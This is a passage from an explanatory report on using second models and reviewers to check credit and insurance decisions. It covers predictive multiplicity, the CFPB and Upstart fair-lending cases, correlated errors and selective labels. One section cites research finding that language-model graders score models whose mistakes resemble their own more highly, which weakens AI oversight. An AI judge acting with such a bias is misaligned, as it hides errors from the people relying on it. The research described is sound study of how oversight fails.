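| The method | A wrongly learned relationship |
| The age of the training records | A relationship that has changed |
| The kinds of applicant in the training records | A kind of case absent from the primary model's training data |
| The inputs | A missing input, or a relationship learned badly without it |

A lender that changes several of these at once won't know which one caused a disagreement. If the second model uses both payroll records and a new method, the lender can train another copy with the new method but without the payroll records. If that copy refuses the parent on leave, the payroll records caused the disagreement. If it approves the parent, the old fields held enough information and the primary model used them badly.

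The same technique works in reverse to test whether the primary model needs an input it already has. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that examines many US lenders, found auto lenders using models with more than a thousand inputs. According to its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), these lenders kept any input purported to improve accuracy, without having to establish by how much. They could have estimated an input's contribution by training a second model without it.

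### When equally accurate models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If two models each get 8% of 10,000 applications wrong, they may agree on every case or disagree on as many as 1,600, depending on how many of their errors involve the same applicants.

Suppose that in a lender's records, people who have held their jobs for a long time also tend to have savings. One model gives most weight to time in the job and another to savings, and both predict default equally well. The model that relies on time in the job would refuse an applicant with a new job and large savings, while the one that relies on savings would approve her. The model that approves her has no information that the other lacks. Her result depends on which model the lender happened to choose, so the disagreement is evidence that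 the choice was arbitrary, not that the primary model is missing a fact.

The choice can be as trivial as a random seed, as the tests of ensembles on German loan applicants showed. A lender can check for this by retraining the primary model, say, 20 times with different seeds. If 11 copies approve the applicant and nine refuse her, the lender learns little from a second model's disagreement. If all 20 refuse her and a second model built with another method approves her, the lender has more reason to look for a badly learned relationship. This is only a rough guide, since all the copies can repeat the same mistake.

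The two kinds of disagreement also need different remedies. If an input is missing, the lender should collect it. If several models fit the records equally well, the lender can average them, which makes the result depend less on chance, or choose among them by a criterion other than accuracy. In the United States, the most important such criterion has been the size of the gap in outcomes between racial groups.

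### Card lenders examined by the CFPB

Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a lending practice can be discriminatory even if nobody intended to discriminate. The law firm Relman Colfax set out the test in three steps. Does the model put a protected group at a disadvantage? Does it serve a legitimate business need? If both answers are yes, is there an alternative that serves the need and disadvantages the group less? Someone has to build a second model to answer the last question.

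CFPB examiners built alternative models for several credit card lenders whose approvals and prices were less favorable to Black and Hispanic applicants than to white ones. They used open-source software that adjusts a model to reduce such gaps. The examiners kept each lender's credit strategy, its type of machine-learning algorithm and its external settings, so a different lending policy could not explain the results. In January 2025, the CFPB reported that for most of the models they reviewed, the examiners found an alternative that appeared to reduce the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well.

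The examiners also concluded that the lenders had not searched adequately for such alternatives themselves. They told the lenders to write down what business need each model served, how they would measure it, and why they adopted or rejected each alternative. The lenders had begun to comply by the time the CFPB published its findings.

This suggests that equally accurate models with smaller gaps may be fairly common, at least where nobody has looked for them. But the CFPB named no lenders and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the gaps shrank or how close in accuracy a model had to be to count as "comparable". The dispute over Upstart's model, for which there are figures, was about what counts as comparable accuracy.

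### The dispute over Upstart's model

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data put graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges at a disadvantage. Upstart disputed the analysis. That December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor worked with two analytics firms and published four reports, the last in March 2024.

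The monitor found no evidence that individual inputs were standing in for race, but it found a gap in approvals. It measured the gap by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.85. The monitor investigated any ratio below 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants was below that threshold in each period it tested, but the monitor kept the exact figure confidential.

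To look for alternatives, the monitor, Relman Colfax, trained many versions of the model with different combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and different training settings. It then measured each version's approval ratios and its accuracy using Upstart's own error measure, which combines mistakes about default with mistakes about early repayment. That measure's definition is also confidential, so the points below are useful only for comparison. Relman Colfax focused on two versions.

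| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of Upstart's lending partners | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Both versions improved the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor preferred Model 2 because its error was close enough to the existing model's. The monitor would probably have recommended that Upstart adopt Model 2, but Upstart replaced the existing model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended a standard for judging future alternatives, which Upstart declined to adopt.

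A model's measured accuracy depends on which borrowers are in the test. The monitor calculated that if Upstart repeated the test on other borrowers, the average error would have a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the reported figure and a 95% chance of falling within 20. It argued that Upstart, by using its model knowing this, had implicitly accepted any performance within that range. The monitor concluded that an alternative whose average error was within 10 points should count as serving the business equally well. It chose the narrower range because the alternative's own performance was also uncertain.

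*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2024) describes Upstart's answer, which was to measure the difference between the two models directly and estimate the uncertainty of that difference. This can give the opposite result from checking whether the alternative's average falls within the existing model's range of uncertainty. Suppose the existing model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five groups of borrowers, and the alternative is five points worse on every group. The existing model's average is 500, with a 68% range of about 493 to 507. The alternative's average of 505 is within this range even though it did worse on all five groups.

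Upstart's method is better for deciding whether one model is less accurate than the other. But a real difference can still be too small to matter, which was the monitor's main point. For its best evidence, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018, then tested them on later loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it did better on two of the five groups tested.

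This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers a single quarter, and the monitor chose which inputs to drop using data up to early 2021, so some information from the test period leaked into the alternative model. The monitor acknowledged these problems and interpreted the result cautiously.

The 10-point range is also an odd measure of what matters to a business, because it depends on the amount of testing. The monitor estimated that testing 15 groups of borrowers instead of five would shrink the range to about five points, an estimate it described as probably too narrow. Model 2 would then only just qualify, and with still more testing it could fail, even if the cost of adopting it were the same.

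The monitor also argued that a lender can't plausibly call a loss of accuracy unacceptable if it ignores equal losses elsewhere. Some lenders, for example, tolerate a 5% deterioration in a standard accuracy statistic before they rebuild a model. This argument is weaker against Upstart, which typically requires a gain of just one point to update its model and so evidently values differences much smaller than 4.8 points.

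According to the profit estimates, Upstart would have earned more in fees under either alternative because more applicants would have accepted loans, but its partners, who bear the losses, would have earned less. Upstart told the monitor that it depends on capital from lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, said in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) that bank regulators had given no sign of being comfortable with less accurate predictions of default.

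But the monitor could estimate those profits only by assuming that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, which biases the comparison against any alternative. It knew the assumption was false, because Upstart's model and both alternatives had predicted too many defaults on loans from 2017 and early 2018. Model 4 came closest to the actual number. Stephen Hayes, who led the law firm's part of the work, told American Banker that you are "probably kidding yourself" if you treat a half-percent difference in a development test as the line between profit and loss.

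The monitor also tested default predictions alone, to see whether the alternative models would lead to loans that people couldn't repay. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model did in every range of risk. Model 4 missed more defaulters, but a smaller share of the people it marked as likely defaulters went on to repay. Model 2 therefore looks harmless to borrowers. The test doesn't quite show that investors would be unaffected, because they also lose money when borrowers repay early, and a test of who defaults can miss small errors in price.

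On this evidence, Model 2 was probably a reasonable alternative, but the monitor didn't show that it would have cost investors nothing. Offering loans under Model 2 to a random share of applicants and comparing the returns would have been more informative than further tests on old data. All the models were trained only on loans that Upstart had approved and applicants had accepted. If an earlier model had wrongly turned away some kind of applicant, none of them could have learned that from the repayment records.

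Developers tune a model to do as well as possible on a chosen accuracy measure, so an alternative will usually do slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax warned that if a lender accepts only alternatives that are exactly as accurate, it will rarely if ever adopt one, and even an elaborate search risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed its own technique, in which a separate model detects differences between groups and feeds them back to the lending model during training. Upstart planned to use this mainly when the approval ratio falls below 0.80.

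Upstart (2024) maintained in a joint press release with the two advocacy groups that its measures achieve the same fairness objectives as the monitor's, but the monitor did not validate this claim.

### Federal supervision since 2025

Lenders now have less legal reason to look for such alternatives. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB then changed the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect July 21, 2026, provides that the act does not authorize disparate-impact liability. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the rule as one of several moves by the administration to curb fair lending supervision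 and enforcement.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. The act's text doesn't mention effects, but congressional reports from the 1970s indicate that Congress expected courts to consider them, and regulators had relied on those reports since 1977. The Court did rule in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the CFPB acknowledges, so mortgage lenders still face a legal risk that card issuers and personal lenders may not.

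CFPB examiners still ask whether a lender tests its models for fair lending problems and whether it evaluates their performance for each protected group. These questions are in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Baseline Review Modules* (2026), the questionnaires it issued in July. The module on models has no question about disparate impact or less discriminatory alternatives. An examiner following it could learn that a model predicts badly for one group, but would not be prompted to ask whether an equally good model would refuse fewer of that group's members.

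Several organizations have sued to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others filed a case in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which expects the loser to appeal. Upstart's former monitor, Relman Colfax, has an interest in the outcome because it represents the plaintiffs, who include BLDS, one of the analytics firms that worked on the monitorship (Relman Colfax, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed another suit in October, according to Rouzer (2026).

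States can set their own rules on disparate impact. New Jersey has adopted one, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Unless the court does so, a lender in New Jersey may still have to show that it looked for a less discriminatory model, even if its federal examiner never asks.

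## How shared errors weaken a second check

A second model can reveal only the errors it does not make itself. In the example of 10,000 applications, the second model caught 720 of the primary model's 800 errors, but this assumed that the two models' errors were conditionally independent. Real models often fail on the same applicants, and the check then finds far fewer errors than the lender expects.

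### What independence requires

Let E₁ = 1 if the primary model errs on an application, E₂ = 1 if the second model does, and Y be the right answer. The errors are conditionally independent if, for each right answer y,

P(E₁ = 1 and E₂ = 1 | Y = y) = P(E₁ = 1 | Y = y) × P(E₂ = 1 | Y = y)

In lending, for example, the two models' errors are independent only if the second model is equally likely to refuse an applicant who deserves a loan whether or not the primary model refused them.

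The condition concerns errors rather than decisions because any two decent models will make similar decisions. In the example, the primary model approves 5,840 applications and the second approves 5,800. If those decisions were unrelated, the two sets of approvals would overlap on about 3,390 applications. They overlap on 5,000 because both models are usually right.

Organizational independence means that the checker belongs to another team or comes from another vendor. This removes a motive for overlooking errors, which is a good reason to keep loan officers from reviewing their own loans. But an outsider who reads the same file can still make the same mistake.

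*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite database in which two calculations were supposed to check each other, but both imported the same table of status codes. Both interpreted each code the same way, so comparing them missed every mistake in the table. Someone found the mistakes by reading the source's own definitions. Two credit models have the same weakness if they share a table that translates credit bureau codes. If the table classifies a disputed debt as unpaid, both models will too.

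*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) divides a checker's independence into four parts: its model, the information it sees, the standard it applies, and who is responsible for it. A bank that buys a second model from a new vendor changes the model and the responsible party, but if it supplies the same bureau file and definition of default, the information and the standard stay the same.

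### What correlation costs

Suppose the primary model's error rate is a, the second model's is b, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of cases that both get wrong is

P(both err) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If two models err at rates a and b, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both err is ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). The first term is the overlap that independent errors would have, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, since ρ is the covariance of the errors, P(both err) − ab, divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study models that check each other.

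In the example, a is 8% and b is 10% for both deserving and undeserving applicants. With ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.8% + 0.5 × 8.14%, or about 4.87%. Both models therefore err on 487 applications instead of 80.

| Error correlation | Disagreements | Primary model's errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,640 | 720 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,477 | 639 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 1,152 | 476 | 324 |
| 0.5 | 826 | 313 | 487 |
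| 0.88 | 200 | 0 | 800 |

With each additional 0.1 of correlation, the second model catches about 81 fewer of the primary model's 800 errors. The correlation can't rise above 0.88 here, because the second model makes more errors than the primary model, so some of its errors must be in cases the primary model got right. At that maximum, the second model repeats all 800 errors and adds 200 of its own, so every disagreement is a false alarm.

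Disagreements also become rarer as shared errors make the check worse. The check misses six times as many errors when disagreements fall from 1,640 to 826, but a manager may conclude from the drop that the models are confirming each other. A far better second model, with a 1% error rate and independent errors, would disagree with the primary model on 884 applications and catch 792 of the 800 errors. A disagreement rate of 8% or 9% can therefore mean that the check misses eight errors or 487. The lender can tell which only by reviewing some of the cases where the models agree.

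A second model can still be worth running when its errors correlate with the primary model's. At ρ = 0.5, 38% of the disputed files contain an error by the primary model, compared with 8% of files chosen at random. However, the undisputed files may also contain errors.

### Why hard cases produce shared errors

Two teams can make correlated errors even if they share no data, code or staff. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proved this for software in a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and their argument applies equally to credit models.

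Imagine that a lender could commission many models from teams that never talk to one another. Let θ(x) be the share of those models that would get application x wrong, which measures how difficult the application is. If the lender picks two of the models at random, each errs on x with probability θ(x). The teams worked separately, so both err with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all applications gives

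P(both err) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the mean error rate, so its square is the share of applications both checks would get wrong if their errors were independent. The actual share exceeds this by the variance in difficulty across applications. That variance is zero only if every application is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the same condition always applies to both coins and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither coin affects the other.

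The effect is much larger when a few cases are very hard. Suppose models err on 2% of ordinary applications, which make up 90% of the total, and on 62% of the rest. The mean error rate is again 8%. If two models' errors were independent, both would err on 0.64% of applications. Instead, both err on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.62², or 3.9%, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.44.

| | Ordinary cases | Hard cases | All cases |
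|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Primary model's errors | 180 | 620 | 800 |
| Errors the second model repeats | 4 | 384 | 388 |
| Share of errors caught | 98% | 38% | 52% |

Almost all the missed errors are in the hard applications. The two models agree on 529 of the 1,000 hard applications, and both are wrong on 384 of those, or nearly three in four. When they agree on an ordinary application, they are almost always right.

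An error rate of 62% is high but possible for applicants unlike those in the training data, such as the farmer who applies just after the harvest. A second model trained on similar data is least able to check decisions about these applicants, for whom a lender would most want a second opinion. The lender should therefore send their applications to a human reviewer even if both models agree.

### Programs written by separate teams

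The best-known test of independence also comes from software. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by a vote among the versions, assuming the versions would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 programs by students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work.

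Each of the 27 programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had tested much more thoroughly.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

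Programmers at the two universities made some of the same mistakes. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these values. Knight and Leveson found that about half of all the faults appeared in at least two programs. They attributed these shared faults to the difficulty of the problem and common misconceptions rather than to the written instructions, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

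The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of voting also criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that some critics had misdescribed the experiment.

A repeat of the experiment with AI programmers supports the original main finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same instructions to five AI coding systems running 23 different models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures involved hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions.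 A lender's unclear underwriting guidelines could cause shared errors in the same way, because every checker has to interpret the same rule.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 cases, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one. A lender that adds a second model seems likely to see a similar result, a real improvement but a much smaller one than the independence formula predicts.

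### What credit and insurance judges share

The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared only the problem and the instructions. A lender's two models usually have much more in common, and a reviewer who works from the same file as the models shares some of it too.

| What the judges share | How both can go wrong | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau file | It contains another person's unpaid debt | The creditor's own records |
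| Medical records | The applicant never told a doctor about smoking | A blood or urine test |
| Vendor | Both models use the same vendor's risk score | A model built without that score |
| Training labels | Both models learned to count borrowers who pay late, but always pay, as defaulters | Labels that separate late payment from default |
| Past human decisions | Underwriters used to refuse seasonal workers, and both models learned to do the same | Lending to some seasonal workers and seeing whether they repay |
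| Fraud | The applicant forged a payslip | Records from the employer or tax authority |

Past human decisions are especially hard to deal with because they can also affect the reference decision. If the person who does the fuller assessment follows the old guideline about seasonal workers, the assessor and both models will refuse these workers, and the audit will record no error.

Fraud differs from the other sources of shared error because the applicant chooses the data. A bureau's mistake might lead one model to reject an applicant whom another would approve. But a forger picks an income high enough to be approved comfortably, so a second model that uses the same figure will probably approve the application too, however different its method.

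Shared data also causes trouble for applicants who seek a second opinion by applying to another lender. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when many decision makers use the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. The result is theoretical, and they did not estimate the size of the effect in lending.

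Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared training data makes models fail the same people. They divided the observed rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. In the lending example with ρ = 0.5, this ratio would be 487/80, or about 6. On three fairness datasets, training the models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. The same concern applies when companies share a vendor. They note that 700 companies relied on a single vendor, HireVue, to screen job applicants.

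More training runs on the same records won't fix shared errors if the records are unrepresentative. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains that if most versions of a model fail on a case because of the sample they learned from, reducing their shared error takes more data.

Changing the method or dropping an input may not help much either. Three researchers at the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler trained several kinds of model to predict California house prices (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*). Every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and the correlations were strong, above about 0.7, among two methods based on decision trees and one that adds up a smooth curve for each input. The researchers then built eight versions of one tree-based model, each leaving out a different input, and the errors of all eight were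 still moderately to strongly correlated.

Lenders commonly use tabular data and methods like these, so this work is more relevant to them than most research on shared error. But the correlations can't go straight into the formula above, because Li and colleagues measured how far each predicted price was from the actual price. If a house sold for an unusually high price, even perfect models would all predict too low. Measuring error against repayment has the same problem, because two models that had good reason to approve a borrower who later defaults will seem to have made the same mistake. A lender should therefore measure shared error against reference decisions.

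### Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied shared errors most extensively in language models, because hundreds have answered the same public test questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, versus 13%.

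More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On one leaderboard, agreement was about 5.5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model, but only 2.2 points higher when both models had the same developer. On the other leaderboard, the developer and the underlying design mattered more.

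The 60% figure has no direct equivalent in lending. If the only choices are to approve or refuse, two models that both err on an applicant always make the same mistake. The lender needs to know how often both models err on the same applicant, after allowing for each model's overall error rate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, made this kind of adjustment for 130 models. They compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If an insurer had one language model grade another's summaries of medical records, a similar bias could hide errors.

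Adding more judges brings quickly diminishing returns. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for labeling products in online shops, where 21 judges were worth about 2.6. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones.

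People appeared more independent in Kohli's tests, where human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. However, the tests counted whatever most of 100 people had chosen as the correct answer, even if most of them were mistaken, so the comparison favors people. An audit that treats underwriters' decisions as the correct answers favors human reviewers for the same reason.

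A second model can repeat the first model's errors even when its design is very different. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that only returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Both kinds of model graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's.

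Rao and Callison-Burch then simulated a system in which Jev kept its confident judgments and passed the doubtful ones to a language model. This resembles a lender's referral band around the cut-off. The system often saved money, but it was never more than 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge using the vendors' cheaper models. Some of the apparent errors may not be errors, because the human graders disagreed with one another about most of the cases that Jev got confidently wrong. But Rao and Callison-Burch also found repeated errors where the graders were unanimous.

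Gorbett and colleagues, two of whom work at the bank Capital One, tested whether choosing a second model from another family prevents shared errors. They had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the verdicts. Disagreement between the two models exposed only around 40% of the better model's errors.

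This is partly because those models often got 15% to 20% of cases wrong, so they would have shared many errors even without correlation. A lender with lower error rates might gain more from reducing the correlation. With error rates of 8% and 10%, lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce missed errors from 373 to 292 per 10,000 cases. Nobody has shown that buying a credit model from another vendor lowers the correlation by that much.

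The joint error formula and Eckhardt and Lee's result are mathematical, so they apply to any pair of judges that meets their assumptions. Some of the evidence that shared training data causes shared failures comes from tables like those used in lending. But the finding that more accurate models have more similar errors and the correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 both come from language models, many of which learn from much the same text. Neither has been tested on credit scoring models, so a lender should not use those correlations as estimates for its own models.

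### Finding a less correlated checker

The most useful change is to give the checker information that the primary model lacks, such as payroll records for the parent on leave. Splitting the same records between two models helps much less. When Gorbett and colleagues trained each of their simple classifiers on a separate half of the examples, the error correlation fell by 0.04 for one type of classifier and not at all for the other. For suspected fraud, the new information must come from someone other than the applicant.

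Training the second model on different labels can also help. If a life insurer's primary model learned from decisions made without blood tests, the insurer could train the second model on the risk classes applicants received after full underwriting with blood tests. The second model might then learn which prescription histories tend to accompany an unreported condition.

A different type of judge helps most if it finds different cases difficult. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends Eckhardt and Lee's result to a program that makes errors and another that looks for them. Let θ₁(x) be the probability that one judge errs on case x, and θ₂(x) the probability that the other does. If nothing else links their errors, then

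P(both err) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both judges. If the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair shares fewer errors than independent judges would.

Suppose a human reviewer checks the 10,000 applications, 1,000 of which are hard. She gets 12% of the ordinary cases wrong because she rushes, but only 5% of the hard ones, because she calls the farmer's customers and asks about next year's orders. Her overall error rate is 11.3%, which is worse than the second model's 8%. But she and the primary model would both be wrong on only 53 applications, compared with 388 for the two models.

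Having a human reviewer read all 10,000 cases would cost too much. If the lender could identify the 1,000 hard cases, it could send those to the reviewer and leave the rest to the second model. About 35 of the primary model's errors would then go undetected. This works only if the reviewer judges the cases independently, but reviewers who see the model's decision first may simply follow it.

### Measuring the correlation

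To measure the correlation, a lender needs cases with known answers that neither model saw in training. It can take a random sample, get a reference decision for each case from a fuller assessment, and count how often each model was right. Suppose 1,000 cases give these results:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model right | 869 | 51 |
| Primary model wrong | 31 | 49 |

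The correlation is

ρ = (49 × 869 − 31 × 51) / √(80 × 920 × 100 × 900) ≈ 0.50

The second model caught 31 of the primary model's 80 errors, or 39%. With so few errors, the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 50%. If the primary model's error rate were 1% instead of 8%, the lender would need about 8,000 reference decisions to get the same precision.

The lender should also repeat the calculation separately for wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and for familiar and unfamiliar applicants, where there are enough cases. The overall correlation could be moderate even if the second model catches nearly every error about salaried employees and hardly any about farmers.

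Bommasani and colleagues divided the number of shared errors by the number expected under independence. Here that is 49 divided by eight, or about 6. This ratio is easy to explain but hard to compare across models, because its maximum depends on their error rates. It can't exceed 10 in this sample, but it could reach 100 for two models that each err on 1% of cases. The share of errors caught is usually more useful to a lender.

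Planting errors takes fewer resources than waiting for them to appear in a random sample. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring shared failures on test cases with known flaws. A lender could take old files with sound reference decisions, alter some of the files, for example by adding someone else's debt or inflating the income, and see which changes each checker notices. The results cover only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, so they can't replace the random sample.

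A lender can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of contradictory claims, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. Similarly, a lender could submit two copies of an application that differ only in income. If both models approve the copy with the lower income and refuse the other, they have made the same mistake on at least one copy. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, contradictory answers accounted for 5% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data and how the researchers read the models' verdicts. The remaining shared errors were answers that were consistent but wrong.

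## Measuring errors when the right answer is never seen

Two contradictory answers prove that a model has made a mistake, but an auditor needs the right answers to measure its error rate, and these are often missing. Lenders see repayment only for applicants they approve. This is the problem of selective outcomes, which computer scientists usually call "selective labels". For many other decisions, nobody does the fuller assessment needed for a reference decision. A health insurer, for example, may get a second decision on a refused claim only if the patient appeals.

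### What overrides reveal about the model

Suppose the primary model estimates a 21% default probability for 1,000 applicants with low incomes and refuses them all. Of these, 200 are parents about to return to full pay and have a true risk of 5%, while the other 800 have a true risk of 25%. A reviewer phones the employers and approves the 200 parents, and ten of them default. If a repaid loan earns $600 and a default costs $5,400, as in the earlier example, the reviewer has made the lender $60,000.

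The model's 21% estimate was exactly right for the 1,000 applicants as a group, but the lender sees a default rate of only 5% among the 200 who received loans, and may conclude that the model overestimates risk. If the lender adds those 200 loans to the training data without the date when full pay resumes, the model may learn that people with low incomes rarely default. It would then approve all 1,000, at an average loss of $660 each. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates the risk of people whom someone has already judged likely to repay, not the risk of everyone with the same recorded characteristics.

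Overrides in the other direction also distort the comparison. If the model approves 1,000 people at an estimated risk of 6%, and a reviewer refuses 100 of them whose true risk is 30%, the other 900 might produce 30 defaults, or 3.3%. The model again looks too pessimistic, although its estimate was right for the full 1,000. The reviewer's refusals can never be shown to be wrong, because those applicants get no loan.

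A lender can handle selective outcomes fairly easily if approvals depended only on recorded data, because it can compare applicants with similar records. Statisticians call the unseen outcomes "missing at random" in this case. Overrides based on private information make them "missing not at random", since two applicants with identical records may differ in what the reviewer noticed. *Fighting Sampling Bias* gives the example of staff who refuse applicants because of a county court judgment that the scoring model doesn't include. When the decision maker sees more than the algorithm does, the data may only narrow the algorithm's performance to a range, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows for some measures of loss.

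Retraining may not correct the problem. Applicants also respond to models, for instance by opening or closing accounts to raise their scores. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when applicants react this way, training only on those who were accepted can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that data on all applicants would support. The paper shows this with a mathematical example and does not estimate how far real credit models have drifted.

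### Why a manager may never find out which is better

Seeing outcomes for only some decisions can also keep a manager from ever learning whether to trust the model. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan analyze a person who supervises a machine through a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The person tries to make the best choice each time, but finds out whether the machine was right only if the person acts. They prove that under some conditions the person never settles on whether to trust the machine, and regularly overrules it without ever ignoring it completely. The person may also end up believing the machine is better when it isn't.

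In lending, acting means making the loan. A manager who trusts the model's refusals stops approving those applicants, and so gets no more evidence about whether the refusals are right. A manager who distrusts the model approves some of them, but chooses the ones who look safest. Neither manager learns whether an ordinary refused applicant would have repaid. The result assumes that the manager never lends just to learn, which is realistic for someone whose bonus depends on this year's losses. A lender can avoid the problem by making some loans to gather evidence.

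### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Most lenders would rather not pay for that evidence. They use *reject inference* instead, estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants and adding them to the training data. In one method, called parceling, an analyst sorts refused applicants into bands by score. If accepted borrowers in a band defaulted 20% of the time, the analyst might assume 30% for the refused ones and randomly label 30 of every 100 as defaulters. The lender's own records can't show whether 30% is right.

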